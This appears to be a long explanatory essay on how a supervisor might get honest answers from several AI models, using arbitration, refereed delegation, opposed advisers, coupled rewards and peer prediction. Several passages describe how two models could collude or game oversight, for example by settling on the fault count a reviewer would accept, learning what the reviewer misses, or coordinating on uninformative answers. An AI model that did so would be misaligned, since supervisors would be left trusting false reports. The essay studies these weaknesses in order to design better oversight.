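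Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, had 48 pairs of students bargain for 20 rounds each. Conventional arbitration produced the fewest disputes of the three procedures. Combined arbitration produced the most, even though the parties' offers should have converged under it.

Two later experiments qualify these results. Kritikos objects that the earlier designs used a random draw as the arbitrator, which nobody can sway, and so removed the behaviour that Stevens wanted to prevent. When people arbitrated, a third of negotiations ended in dispute under conventional arbitration, compared with about 10% with no arbitrator and slightly more than 10% under final-offer arbitration.

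Dorobiala and colleagues examined the timing of settlement bargaining. Most earlier experiments had ended the bargaining before the parties submitted their final offers. Under the default rules of the American Arbitration Association, the parties exchange final offers two weeks before the hearing and can still settle. In the Dorobiala experiment, one party knew whether the arbitrator's award would average $1.75 or $3.75. The other knew only that the lower average was twice as likely, and could make one settlement offer. If the better-informed party refused it, the hearing cost each party 75 cents.

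| Experiment | Who decided | Dispute rate under final offers, compared with conventional arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | Random draw | 10 points higher |
| Dickinson (two experiments) | Random draw | 5 to 7 points higher |
| Dorobiala and colleagues, bargaining before final offers | Random draw | 15 points higher |
| Dorobiala and colleagues, bargaining after final offers | Random draw | 4 points lower |
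| Kritikos | A person | Much lower |

The advocates' prediction therefore holds only in some versions of the procedure. A supervisor who wanted AI models to settle would do well to make them submit binding answers before negotiating.

In Kritikos's experiment, final-offer arbitration also changed what the parties agreed on. The share of bargains that split the money equally rose from less than half without an arbitrator to 80% under final offers. Kritikos concludes that the negotiators were adjusting to the award they expected. An arbitrator could be expected to find an equal split fair, so the parties adopted it in advance. Two AI models could similarly agree on the number of faults that a reviewer would find plausible.

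Baseball, the most famous use of the procedure, provides little evidence about this danger. Dorobiala and colleagues note that player statistics and the contracts of similar players are public, so a baseball arbitrator can see most of what the two sides see. A supervisor, however, needs help from AI models because the models can see more than the supervisor can.

### What two AI models would need

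The procedure needs questions whose answers lie on a scale, such as estimates, prices and probabilities. If one model must argue for "yes" and the other for "no", neither can moderate its offer, and the reviewer simply picks a winner, as in AI debate.

The models also need a reason to avoid the hearing. Training usually pushes a model towards a higher average reward, so it has no particular reason to avoid a gamble. The supervisor can supply one by penalizing both models whenever they call the reviewer. If they expect an average of 40 from the hearing, a penalty of 5 each makes any settlement between 35 and 45 better for both. A penalty of 40 widens the range to between 0 and 80, which includes the true figure of 70, but nothing in the rules would lead the models to pick 70 over 20 or 50.

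Both models must make similar forecasts of the reviewer's decision, or optimism will keep them from agreeing. People learn this through practice. Bolton and Katok had 25 pairs bargain for 12 rounds, with a conventional arbitrator to decide if they failed to agree, and disputes fell from 37% in the first six rounds to 22% in the last six. Among 25 pairs without an arbitrator, disputes fell from 18% to 7%. The pairs learned from disputes to make smaller demands, but they learned more slowly when an arbitrator softened the consequences of failure.

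AI models can practise far more than people, and as their forecasts improve, they should settle more often. But they will also learn which faults the reviewer tends to overlook, and a settlement at 40 looks the same whether the program has 40 faults or has 70 of which the reviewer would have found only 40.

The best protection is a better reviewer. If hearings are rare, the supervisor can use one who is far too slow to check every answer, such as a team of engineers who spend three weeks on one program. The team would still have to rule on some disputes during training so that the models could learn from its rulings how to settle. It would also have to be right on average about the programs, including those with faults that are hard to find. If it would miss 30 of the 70 faults, two well-trained models would settle at 40.

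## Challenge procedures: the judge checks one small step

Final-offer arbitration needs a reserve judge who gets the whole question right on average. Challenge procedures require less of the judge. When the parties disagree, each can challenge the other's claims and narrow the dispute until it concerns something small enough for the judge to check.

Suppose two bookkeepers add up eight invoices, and one gets 360 while the other gets 370. The judge asks both for their running total after the fourth invoice. Both say 180, so they disagree about a later invoice. The judge then asks for their totals after the sixth invoice, which are 270 and 280, and after the fifth, which are both 220. The disagreement is therefore about the sixth invoice, which one read as 50 and the other as 60. The judge checks only that invoice.

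Computer scientists call such procedures refereed games. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) introduced them with the example of two lawyers before a busy judge. Both lawyers know the case thoroughly, but one wants the judge to learn the facts, which favor his client, and the other wants to mislead the judge. The judge doesn't know which lawyer is which. In the mathematical version, the judge can do only quick computations, while the parties have unlimited computing power and at least one of them is honest.

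Suppose one party says White can force a win from a position in a board game, and the other says Black can. The judge can't work out who is right but can have each party play the side it picked. The honest party has picked the winning side and plays perfectly, so it wins. The judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see how the game ends. Feige and colleagues use this idea to show that the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that AI debate can settle in theory.

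Longer exchanges let the judge settle more problems. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) cites a result by Feige and Kilian that a judge who asks many rounds of private questions can settle any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. *Short Quantum Games* (Gutoski, 2005) explains that a judge who questions a single untrusted party can settle only problems in PSPACE. Consulting an opponent as well therefore appears to extend what a weak judge can find out, as long as one party is honest.

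### Forty rounds for a trillion steps

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) made the idea usable for ordinary programs, without requiring parties with unlimited computing power. A client with a weak computer gives the same program to several servers and is guaranteed to find the correct result if at least one server is honest. They call this refereed delegation and built a prototype that works on Windows programs.

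The search works as it did for the invoices. A program changes the computer's memory one step at a time. If two servers start from the same memory and report different results, there must be a first step after which their memory states differ. The judge asks both for the state of the memory halfway through. If the two states match, the judge searches the second half, and if not, the first. Each round halves the number of steps left to search, so a program of 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion, takes 40 rounds, and doubling its length adds only one more. Checking the whole program at one step per second would take about 35,000 years. When one step remains, the servers agree on the state before it but not on the state after it, so at least one of them is wrong. The judge runs that step to check their answers.

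Each time, the servers send only a short digital fingerprint of their memory, which is enough to show whether two states match. They also commit to a fingerprint of the entire computation at the start, so they can't change its history during the search.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapt this procedure in *Verde* to the training and running of language models. A customer pays several companies to train the same model on the same data. If their results differ, the judge finds the training step where they diverge, then the single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. A cryptographic proof that a single company did the work correctly would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) report in *Refereed Learning*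 that a refereed delegation protocol is already in commercial use, and they cite Verde, from the company Gensyn.

This works only if honest companies get exactly the same result. Computers round after each addition, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and different chips often use different orders. The search would then flag a step as wrong when nobody had cheated. Verde's software makes every chip use the same order. That added 67% to the training time of a Llama model with a billion parameters on one graphics chip, and 374% on a smaller one.

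Verde determines whether a company trained the model as instructed. If the training data contain a false claim and the model learns it, every honest company will deliver the same flawed model, so the judge will have no dispute to settle.

### When both parties only want to be paid

*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that one party is honest. Its Minimal Refereed Mechanism assigns the same program to Alice and Bob, who each want as much money for as little work as possible. If their reports match, the judge accepts the result and pays both slightly more than the cost of running the program. If the reports differ, the judge runs the halving search, pays a large reward to a party that passes every check, and pays the loser nothing.

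Suppose running the program costs 10, matching reports earn 12 each and the winner of a dispute earns 24. If Alice and Bob both run the program, each gains 2. If they both submit the same invented result, each gains 12. But Alice can then gain 14 by running the program and winning the dispute. Bob can do the same, so the false agreement is not an equilibrium. Kong and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments, both parties run the program honestly in every equilibrium. The judge only has to check whether the two reports match.

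The winner's reward depends on a correct step of computation, unlike in the matching game, so the truth affects the parties' incentives even if the judge never runs that step.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Alice and Bob care only about their payments and the cost of their work.
- They can't make a binding agreement to share the money. Both would be better off inventing a result together, so a side deal they could enforce would defeat the mechanism.
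- The fingerprints behave like ideal ones, which nobody can forge or guess.
- The program is fully specified, so two correct runs give the same result.

Even then, honesty is not the best reply to every strategy. If Bob stops after 600 of 1,000 steps and makes up the ending, Alice can run 601 steps, make up her own ending and still win, because the search stops at the first step where they differ and she is right about that step. This is not an equilibrium, since Bob could then gain by running 602 steps. But a party facing a careless opponent may have reason to run only slightly more of the computation than the opponent does.

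Paying both parties for routine work also avoids a problem in systems that reward only successful challenges. In TrueBit, one user posts a result with a deposit and anyone may challenge it. Kong and colleagues note that in equilibrium, its users sometimes skip the work and report at random. If posted results were always correct, challengers would earn nothing for checking and would stop, which would make it safe to post a false result.

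#### Paying one party to check the other

Some answers are easier to check than to find. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, give an example in which the judge asks whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. The first party gets $1 for saying "no". To say "yes", it must supply a colouring, which the judge passes to the second party without reading it. If the second party approves the colouring, it gets $1 and the first party gets $2. To object, the second party must name two linked points with the same colour, and the judge looks at only those two. If the objection is correct, the second party gets $2 and the first gets nothing. If it is false, the first party gets $2 and the second gets nothing.

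The second party therefore objects only to faulty colourings. Knowing this, the first party supplies a correct colouring if one exists, because $2 is better than $1, and otherwise says "no". This works even if neither party is honest by nature.

However, nobody checks a "no". The judge believes it only because the first party would have earned more with a correct colouring, and Chen and colleagues assume that the parties have unlimited computing power to find one. A real AI model that missed an existing colouring would also take the $1, and the judge would wrongly conclude that none exists.

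### Choosing between two models with one experiment

The halving search can also help a supervisor choose between two AI models whose inner workings nobody has specified. In an example from *Refereed Learning*, a researcher has two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a prediction requires making the proteins in a laboratory and imaging them, so the researcher wants to check as few as possible.

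If the researcher only wants to avoid choosing a much worse model, a random sample of proteins is enough. Two opposed parties, who might favour different models, report what each model predicts for the sampled proteins and what an experiment would show. If the parties disagree, the researcher checks one disputed value and from then on trusts the party that was right.

When both models are very accurate, a random sample may contain no protein on which they differ. Canetti and colleagues solve this by having the parties help the researcher sample only from cases where the models differ. To check that the sample is fair, the researcher needs totals over all possible inputs, such as the number on which the models differ. One party states the total and how it divides between two halves of the inputs. If the total is false, the figure for at least one half is also false, and the other party points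 to that half. The researcher repeats this with the disputed half until one input remains, then checks that input. For inputs described by 40 yes/no features, again about a trillion in all, this takes 40 rounds.

They prove that a researcher who consults the ground truth once will, with high probability, choose a model whose error rate exceeds the better model's by at most a small margin, which the researcher sets in advance. With a margin of 10%, if the better model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the chosen one is wrong at most 1.1 times in 1,000. If some errors are worse than others, the guarantee is weaker, and the chosen model's average error can be up to slightly more than three times the better model's. With only one untrusted party to help, the researcher would have to consult the ground truth on almost every possible input to do as well.

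The researcher does less work, but the parties do more. In general they may have to examine every possible input, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no protocol with this kind of guarantee can always avoid exponential work. At least one party must also follow the protocol honestly. Canetti and colleagues suggest that two strategic parties with opposed goals would often work as well, and cite the commercial use of refereed delegation as evidence, though not proof.

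### A priced choice instead of a check

Economists have a challenge procedure for facts the judge can't check even in part. Moore and Repullo (1988) replaced the check with a choice that makes sense only if the challenge is justified.

Suppose a seller has built a machine that is worth 100 to the buyer if it is good and 60 if it is poor. The buyer and seller both know which it is, but a court can't tell. Their contract has three stages.

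1. The buyer reports the quality. A report of "good" means a price of 70, and "poor" means a price of 30.
2. The seller may challenge a report of "poor".
3. If the seller does, the buyer pays a fine of 50 and may then buy the machine for 85. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the 85 and the fine. If the buyer declines, the seller keeps a machine it has no use for and must also pay a fine of 50, and both fines go to a third party.

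| What happens | Buyer's gain if the machine is good | Buyer's gain if it is poor | What the seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports "good" | 30 | −10 | 70 |
| Buyer reports "poor", no challenge | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Challenge, buyer accepts | −35 | −75 | 135 |
| Challenge, buyer declines | −50 | −50 | −50 |

We can predict the outcome by working backward from the last stage. After a challenge, the buyer accepts a good machine, which is worth more than 85, and declines a poor one. The seller therefore challenges a false report of "poor" and accepts a true one. A buyer with a good machine expects to lose 35 by lying and gain 30 by being honest. Honest reporting is the only equilibrium in which every choice would still make sense if the parties faced it. The parties never reach the third stage, and the court never needs to learn the machine's quality.

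The priced choice works because a good machine is worth more to the buyer than a bad one. An AI model rewarded only for its reports has no such stake in the answer. A bet, as in the odds game, could give it one, but then someone would have to find out the truth.

#### When the parties are almost certain

Both parties must also know the fact for certain, and each must know that the other does. Suppose instead that good and poor machines are equally common, and that the buyer and the seller each inspect the machine independently and are right 99% of the time. If the buyer always reports honestly, a seller who saw a good machine and hears a report of "poor" can infer that the buyer saw a poor one. The two inspections are equally reliable and cancel out, so the machine is as likely to be good as poor. It is worth 80 on average, and the buyer would decline to pay 85 for it. A challenge would therefore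 cost the seller 50, so the seller accepts the report. But then a buyer who saw a good machine can safely report "poor" and save 40.

Honest reporting is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the same argument applies if the inspections are right 99.9% of the time. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) prove in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* that even arbitrarily small uncertainty can prevent the mechanism from producing approximately truthful reports. Such uncertainty also creates equilibria with bad outcomes. Aghion and colleagues find a similar weakness in every mechanism that uses successive stages to get around Maskin's condition on preferences.

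*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that people usually know their own preferences better than others do, and so studies a narrower range of uncertainty. That assumption is reasonable for a buyer who knows what a machine is worth to the business, but it offers less reassurance about two AI models that are both estimating the same outside fact, such as whether a program has a security hole.

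#### Revenge in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017) tested this mechanism in a laboratory with buyers and sellers (*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*). In a substantial number of cases, people did not report honestly, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, trace the problem to the fines, which provoke people to retaliate against justified challenges. In the machine example, a buyer who lied and was fined can retaliate by declining the good machine, which costs the buyer 15 and the seller 185. If the seller thinks this is more than about 57% likely, the seller does better to accept the lie than to challenge it, so the buyer can lie freely. Fehr and colleagues designed a new mechanism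 using a theory that accounts for people's wish to return kindness and unkindness, and it achieved high rates of truth-telling.

Training can give AI models the same motive as resentment, even if they don't feel it. If a supervisor rewards each model for doing better than its rival, a model benefits from giving up 15 to make the rival lose 185. The mechanism needs models that care only about their own reward, so rewarding them for beating each other would undermine it.

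### Which questions break into checkable steps

The procedure avoids these difficulties when the judge can check a step directly. It suits computations, sums and formal proofs, where a wrong result means at least one step is definitely wrong and anyone who repeats that step can see the mistake.

Checking one step can fail on many questions that people would like to ask AI. Suppose a model argues in 1,000 steps that a new drug is safe. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. An opponent may know that the argument is weak but have no step to challenge, because a judge would correctly find each one convincing on its own.

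The halving search also needs both parties to follow the same procedure. Two honest models may reach opposite conclusions about a drug by using different studies and chains of reasoning. They then have no shared starting point and no first step where their reasoning diverges.

A supervisor can sometimes replace a question with one that has a checkable answer. For example, a supervisor who needs to know whether a program is safe can reward a second model for finding an input that makes it crash, and then run the program on that input. If the program crashes, the supervisor knows it is unsafe. If the model finds no such input, the supervisor learns only that this model failed to find one, which is useful to the extent that the model is good at finding crashes and the reward motivates it to try.

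For questions that do break into steps, the procedure is reliable only if at least one party is honest or has a reason to be. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that if all the companies cheat, Verde will expose all but one and accept that one's wrong result. Suppose both bookkeepers misread the third invoice as 10 less than it was, so the true total is 380. Their running totals still match after the fourth invoice, and the judge still finds that they first differ at the sixth. If that invoice is for 60, the judge rules correctly on it but accepts the wrong total of 370.

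Adding parties makes it more likely that one of them is right. Feige and colleagues extend their procedure to any number of parties by setting two who disagree against each other, discarding the loser and repeating. If one of ten bookkeepers read every invoice correctly, nine contests are enough to find the correct total. If all ten misread the third invoice in the same way, none of the contests will be about it.

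## Opposed biases: rewarding two rivals for coming together

Challenge procedures need a judge who can check a step and at least one party with an incentive to be right. Economists have asked whether a decision-maker who can check nothing could still learn the truth from two advisers who both want to mislead. If the advisers want to push the decision in different directions, each one's bias may limit how far the other can mislead the decision-maker.

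### Advisers who push in different directions

A single biased adviser can reveal only part of what it knows. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled cheap talk, which is advice that costs nothing to give and that nobody can verify. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the adviser wants the decision-maker to choose a number 0.12 above it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses this model as a benchmark for language models, works out the most informative equilibrium. The adviser reports only whether the answer is above or below 0.26, and the decision-maker chooses 0.63 if it is above and 0.13 if it is below. An adviser who sees exactly 0.26 would like 0.38, which is equally far from both choices. If the bias is only 0.01, the adviser can report which of seven ranges contains the answer.

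*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who must choose a number and consults two biased advisers in turn. Consulting the second adviser never helps if both want a higher number than the decision-maker does, but it always helps if one wants a higher number and the other a lower one. Even then, the decision-maker doesn't learn everything the advisers know. A longer debate in which the opposed advisers can rebut each other may reveal the rest.

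Advisers who report at the same time can reveal everything they know even if they share a bias. If both want too high a number, the decision-maker can adopt the lower of their two reports. An adviser whose rival is honest then gains nothing by exaggerating. But if they agree beforehand to add the same amount, neither gains by reporting the truth instead, because that would lower the number adopted.

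With opposed biases, simultaneous reports can also reveal the truth if the scale of possible answers is long enough. But the decision-maker must respond to some disagreements by adopting an extreme belief, such as that the answer lies at one end of the scale. Battaglini's 1999 draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* proves that on a single scale, truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium if each adviser has even a tiny chance of misreading the facts.

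#### Asking each adviser about the other's interest

The published version, Battaglini (2002), shows that the problem largely disappears when the decision has two dimensions. Suppose a town must decide how much steel and concrete to put into a bridge. A steel company's adviser wants 10 tonnes too much steel but the right amount of concrete. A concrete company's adviser wants 10 tonnes too much concrete but the right amount of steel. The town can ask the steel adviser about concrete and the concrete adviser about steel, and neither has a reason to lie.

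The advisers might try to trade favours. Suppose each one's loss is the squared distance between the town's choice and the one it wants. If both report honestly, each loses 100. If each overstates the other's material by 5 tonnes, each loses only 5² + 5² = 50. But a steel adviser who breaks the deal and reports the concrete honestly loses only 25. The concrete adviser has the same temptation, so the deal fails unless they can enforce it.

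The method also works when the biases overlap. Suppose one adviser wants 10 extra tonnes of both materials, while the other wants 10 more of steel and 10 less of concrete, so both want too much steel. The town asks the first adviser how much more steel than concrete the bridge needs, and the second for the total weight. Overstating the difference would give the first adviser more steel but equally less concrete, so it would gain nothing. Overstating the total would give the second adviser more steel but also more concrete, which it doesn't want. If they report a difference of 20 and a total of 100, the town correctly uses 60 tonnes of steel and 40 of concrete.

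The directions of the biases matter, but their sizes don't. If one adviser wants 10 more of both materials and the other wants 10 less of both, their biases are exactly opposite, but both are neutral only about the difference between the two amounts, so the town has no neutral adviser to ask about the total. For the method to work, each adviser must be neutral about something on which the other is biased, both must know the facts, and the town must know the directions of their biases.

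*Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment with people in which the full truth came out in some settings, but usually only part of it did. According to an earlier account of the experiment, *Communication With Multiple Senders and Multiple Dimensions*, the advisers supplied nearly enough information, but the decision-makers often failed to combine it because they treated the dimensions as separate choices. A computer could do this arithmetic, but finding out the direction of an AI model's bias is much harder.

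### Competition between biased AI models

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) assume a condition on the whole market of models instead of assuming that each model's bias is known. In their main example, a doctor consults AI models from several drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

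Suppose there are two drugs, each right for half the patients. The right drug is worth 10 to the doctor and the wrong one nothing. Each company values the result as the doctor does, plus 15 if the doctor prescribes its own drug and minus 15 if the doctor prescribes its rival's. If both models withhold what they know and the doctor always prescribes drug A, the doctor gets 5 on average, company A gets 20 and company B gets −10. Company B would do better to offer an honest model. The doctor would switch to it and prescribe each drug half the time, and company B would get 10.

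The same reasoning rules out every other outcome that is bad for the doctor. The two companies' payoffs always average to the doctor's, because their interests in selling drugs cancel out. If the doctor does worse than under honest advice, so does at least one company, and that company gains by offering an honest model.

In general, the user's utility u must be close to a weighted average of the providers' utilities U₁, …, Uₖ. For every action and state of the world, the condition is

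|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε,

where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1, and c is any constant. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user then does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1. This holds without further assumptions about the available information if the user tries all the models and then picks one. If the user consults all of them each time, the basic theorem also requires that an aligned model could tell the user the best action.

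The condition fails when the providers share a bias. Suppose many patients need no drug, and both companies lose 15 whenever the doctor prescribes nothing. No weighted average cancels that loss, so the theorem no longer guarantees the doctor anything useful. Both companies may prefer to keep quiet about the patients who need no treatment.

A market could also meet the condition if many developers tried to build aligned models and their mistakes scattered independently around what the user wants. With 10 possible actions and 10 states of the world, the paper's formula implies that 415 models are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. This bound is conservative, so fewer might be enough. But models that all learned the same mistake from similar training data would not meet the condition, however many there were.

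#### Why the providers must react to each other

Collecting opinions from opposed sources is not enough. Collina and colleagues give the example of a court whose payoff is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor gains only from a conviction and the defence lawyer only from an acquittal, and each gains more if the verdict they want is correct. The two lawyers' payoffs add up to the court's.

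Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the court would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. After an "innocent" report, guilt and innocence are equally likely, so the court acquits, as it does whenever it is in doubt. It reaches the right verdict two thirds of the time and gets 5/3 on average.

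Once the prosecutor takes the defence lawyer's strategy into account, the prosecutor would abandon this arrangement, because it gives 2/3 on average while revealing the truth would give 4/3. In every equilibrium between the two lawyers, the court gets its maximum of 2.

#### What the experiments tested

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a mixture of models can match a user better than any single model. They had a language model stand in for the user and rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, then made 100 imperfect copies of it by rewording its instructions. The best weighted average of the copies' ratings had 52% less squared error than the best single copy. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 71%, although a simple average did worse than the best single model. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any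 one of the models did.

The researchers fitted the weights on some of the ratings and tested them on the rest. The theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, so a user doesn't have to know them. But checking whether a market meets the condition requires examples of what the user really wants. The tests also concerned tastes and moral judgements, where the person's own view is the standard, rather than facts they might have wrong.

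A second set of experiments calculated equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often did much better when a second provider joined the first. These were calculations from payoff tables, so they don't show whether language models or their developers would find the equilibria.

The theory also assumes that each provider commits to how its model will behave before the user chooses. Collina and colleagues argue that releasing a model with fixed weights is such a commitment. *Truthful AI Advisors* argues that cheap talk is the better starting point, because language models usually give advice after seeing the question and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. Commitment is the closer description if the user can test a fixed model thoroughly, but cheap talk is closer if the model changes during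 use. Collina and colleagues concede that cheap talk may become more relevant as AI agents keep more memory.

A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers users who want different things. It extends the guarantee to every user if providers can tailor a model to each one and a similar market condition holds. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, there can be an equilibrium in which users learn essentially nothing useful from the models. A provider may withhold information from all users to prevent some of them from acting on it.

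### Rewards that depend on the gap

A supervisor who controls the rewards can create rivalry directly instead of relying on a market to produce it. Bergemann and colleagues study two agents that both know the right action θ, which could be the true number of faults in a program. The agents choose actions a₁ and a₂ at the same time. The designer wants both actions to equal θ, and its loss is the sum of the two squared errors. Agent 1 wants its own action to be θ + b₁, agent 2 wants its own to be θ + b₂, and each agent's loss is the squared distance between its action and the one it wants. Without rewards, each agent picks the action it wants.

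The designer doesn't know θ or the biases b₁ and b₂, but it does know that the biases lie on a particular downward-sloping curve through the origin, b₂ = f(b₁). If one agent's bias is positive, the other's is negative, and each agent can work out the other's bias from its own.

The rewards depend only on the gap between the actions, D = a₂ − a₁. Because the curve slopes downward, each difference b₂ − b₁ belongs to just one pair of biases. Let g be the function that recovers b₁ from that difference, and let η be a small positive number that the designer chooses. The rewards are

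r₁ = 2η ∫ g(s) ds + D²/2

r₂ = −2η ∫ (g(s) + s) ds + D²/2,

where both integrals run from 0 to D/η.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that these rewards produce exactly one equilibrium, in which D = η(b₂ − b₁). The gap therefore reveals the difference between the biases, and the curve turns that difference into the biases themselves. At this gap, the rewards push back against each agent's bias just hard enough to leave the actions at equal distances on either side of θ:

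a₁ = θ − η(b₂ − b₁)/2 and a₂ = θ + η(b₂ − b₁)/2.

The total loss is η²(b₂ − b₁)²/2, which the designer can make as small as it likes by choosing a smaller η.

#### Two opposite biases

The simplest curve is b₂ = −b₁, where the biases are equal and opposite. With η = 0.1, both rewards reduce to −4.5D², a penalty for disagreement. If the biases are −1 and 1, this penalty moves the agents' choices from θ − 1 and θ + 1 to θ − 0.1 and θ + 0.1, which reduces the total loss from 2 to 0.02.

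At θ − 0.1, agent 1 is still 0.9 above the action it wants, so moving down slightly would reduce its own loss at a rate of 1.8 per unit. But the move would also widen the gap of 0.2, which would raise the penalty at the same rate. Agent 2 faces the same tradeoff in the opposite direction. Neither agent has become honest, and the designer has no other source of information about θ.

#### Two equal biases

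If both agents instead have a bias of 1 under the same rewards, both choose θ + 1, the action each prefers. They agree exactly, so they incur no penalty. The total loss is 2, the same as without the rewards.

The agents' first-order conditions, which must hold at each one's best action, explain the difference. For these rewards they are

a₁ − θ = b₁ + 4.5D and a₂ − θ = b₂ − 4.5D.

Adding the two equations cancels the gap, so the agents' average error equals their average bias. Subtracting one from the other gives D = (b₂ − b₁)/10. The penalty therefore cuts the gap between the agents by nine tenths but leaves their average error unchanged.

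| Biases | Errors with the rewards | Total loss without the rewards | Total loss with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | −0.1 and 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 4 | 2.02 |
| −1 and 3 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 10 | 2.08 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

A smaller η would bring the agents in the second and third rows closer together, but around θ + 1 rather than θ. A supervisor who sees only the gap between the agents would be most confident in the last row, because on the assumed curve they agree exactly only if neither is biased. A shared mistake about the facts has the same effect as a shared bias. If both agents believe that a program has 40 faults when it has 70, the rewards bring them together around 40.

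#### What the designer has to know

Opposite signs are not enough, as the biases of −1 and 3 show. But the designer could correct this pair if it knew in advance that agent 2's bias is always three times as large as agent 1's and in the opposite direction. With the curve b₂ = −3b₁ and η = 0.1, the rewards become −2D² for agent 1 and −7D² for agent 2, so they now penalize the more biased agent more for the same disagreement. The actions land 0.2 on either side of θ, and the loss falls from 2.08 to 0.08.

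So the rewards can remove a bias that both models share if the designer has already allowed for it, much as the town found the right amount of steel although both its advisers wanted too much. In both cases, the correction comes from what the decision-maker knows about the biases. It is not enough for the designer to know that two AI models disagree, or even that they lean in opposite directions.

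Bergemann and colleagues warn that penalising disagreement may not by itself push the agents towards the right action, because "they might simply choose the same fixed action". In their model, the actions depend on θ because each agent already prefers to be a fixed distance from it. Two models with only the −4.5D² reward would score equally well with any matching answers, as in the game that rewards models for matching.

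Even with the right preferences, making η very small could slow training. Suppose agent 1 has a bias of −1 and agent 2 is currently 5 units above θ. With η = 0.1, agent 1's best reply is about 1.1 units closer to θ than agent 2's action. With η = 0.01, it is only about 0.1 units closer, because moving away from agent 2 is penalized so heavily. Agents that learn by adjusting to each other would then take much longer to approach the truth.

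In practice, two models' biases could be any pair of numbers rather than points on a known curve. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards can't achieve the ideal result in that case. They leave open how best to couple the agents' rewards and whether the approach extends to more complicated settings. Their separate theorem on peer scoring doesn't depend on the curve, but it requires the designer to know what each type of agent believes about the other.

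## Peer prediction: scoring answers against each other

Coupled rewards work only if the designer knows how the agents' biases are related, whereas peer prediction relies on how their evidence is related. It scores a report by its statistical relation to another party's reports, without comparing either with the ground truth. Two models that examine the same program should agree more often than chance if both report what they find, because the program influences both findings.

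Peer prediction uses the fact that a model's evidence changes how it expects an honest peer to answer. In the example where paying two models to match failed, "yes" was correct in 90% of cases and each model's evidence was correct 80% of the time. Suppose the question is whether a program is safe. A model whose evidence points to "no" expects an honest peer to answer "yes" with probability 0.62, but a model whose evidence points to "yes" expects that answer with probability 0.78.

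### Scoring the forecast behind an answer

A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. It is strictly proper if any other forecast has a worse expected score. Two examples are the quadratic penalty (p − y)² from the odds game and the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

These rules normally can't be applied until the truth is known. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) replace the truth with another person's report. Their examples include reviews of restaurants and research proposals. A reviewer only has to report an opinion. The system uses that opinion to forecast another reviewer's report, then scores the forecast against what the other reviewer reported.

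In the program example, "no" counts as a forecast that the peer will say "yes" with probability 0.62, and "yes" counts as a forecast of 0.78. Suppose Model A's evidence points to "no" and Model B is honest. A's expected quadratic penalty is 0.237 if it answers "no" and 0.265 if it answers "yes". So A does better by answering "no", even though it expects B to answer "yes".

The supervisor has to know the probabilities 0.62 and 0.78, which depend on how common safe programs are and how accurate the models are. Suppose the supervisor wrongly believes that half of all programs are safe. "Yes" then counts as a forecast of 0.68 and "no" as one of 0.32. Both 0.62 and 0.78 are closer to 0.68 than to 0.32, so a model scores best by answering "yes" whatever its evidence. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past reviews, but this works only if those reviews were honest.

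Even with the right probabilities, the models do better by always answering "yes" than by being honest. Each then gets a penalty of 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 for honest reporting. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that this is unavoidable when two parties answer a single yes/no question. Any incentive-compatible mechanism that asks only for their answers has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher reward than honesty. Experimental results differ on how often people find such equilibria. They caused no apparent trouble in one study, but its participants had many possible answers, which made it harder to coordinate on one.

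### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), if the probabilities aren't known in advance, the mechanism can either collect them from the parties or give the parties many similar questions.

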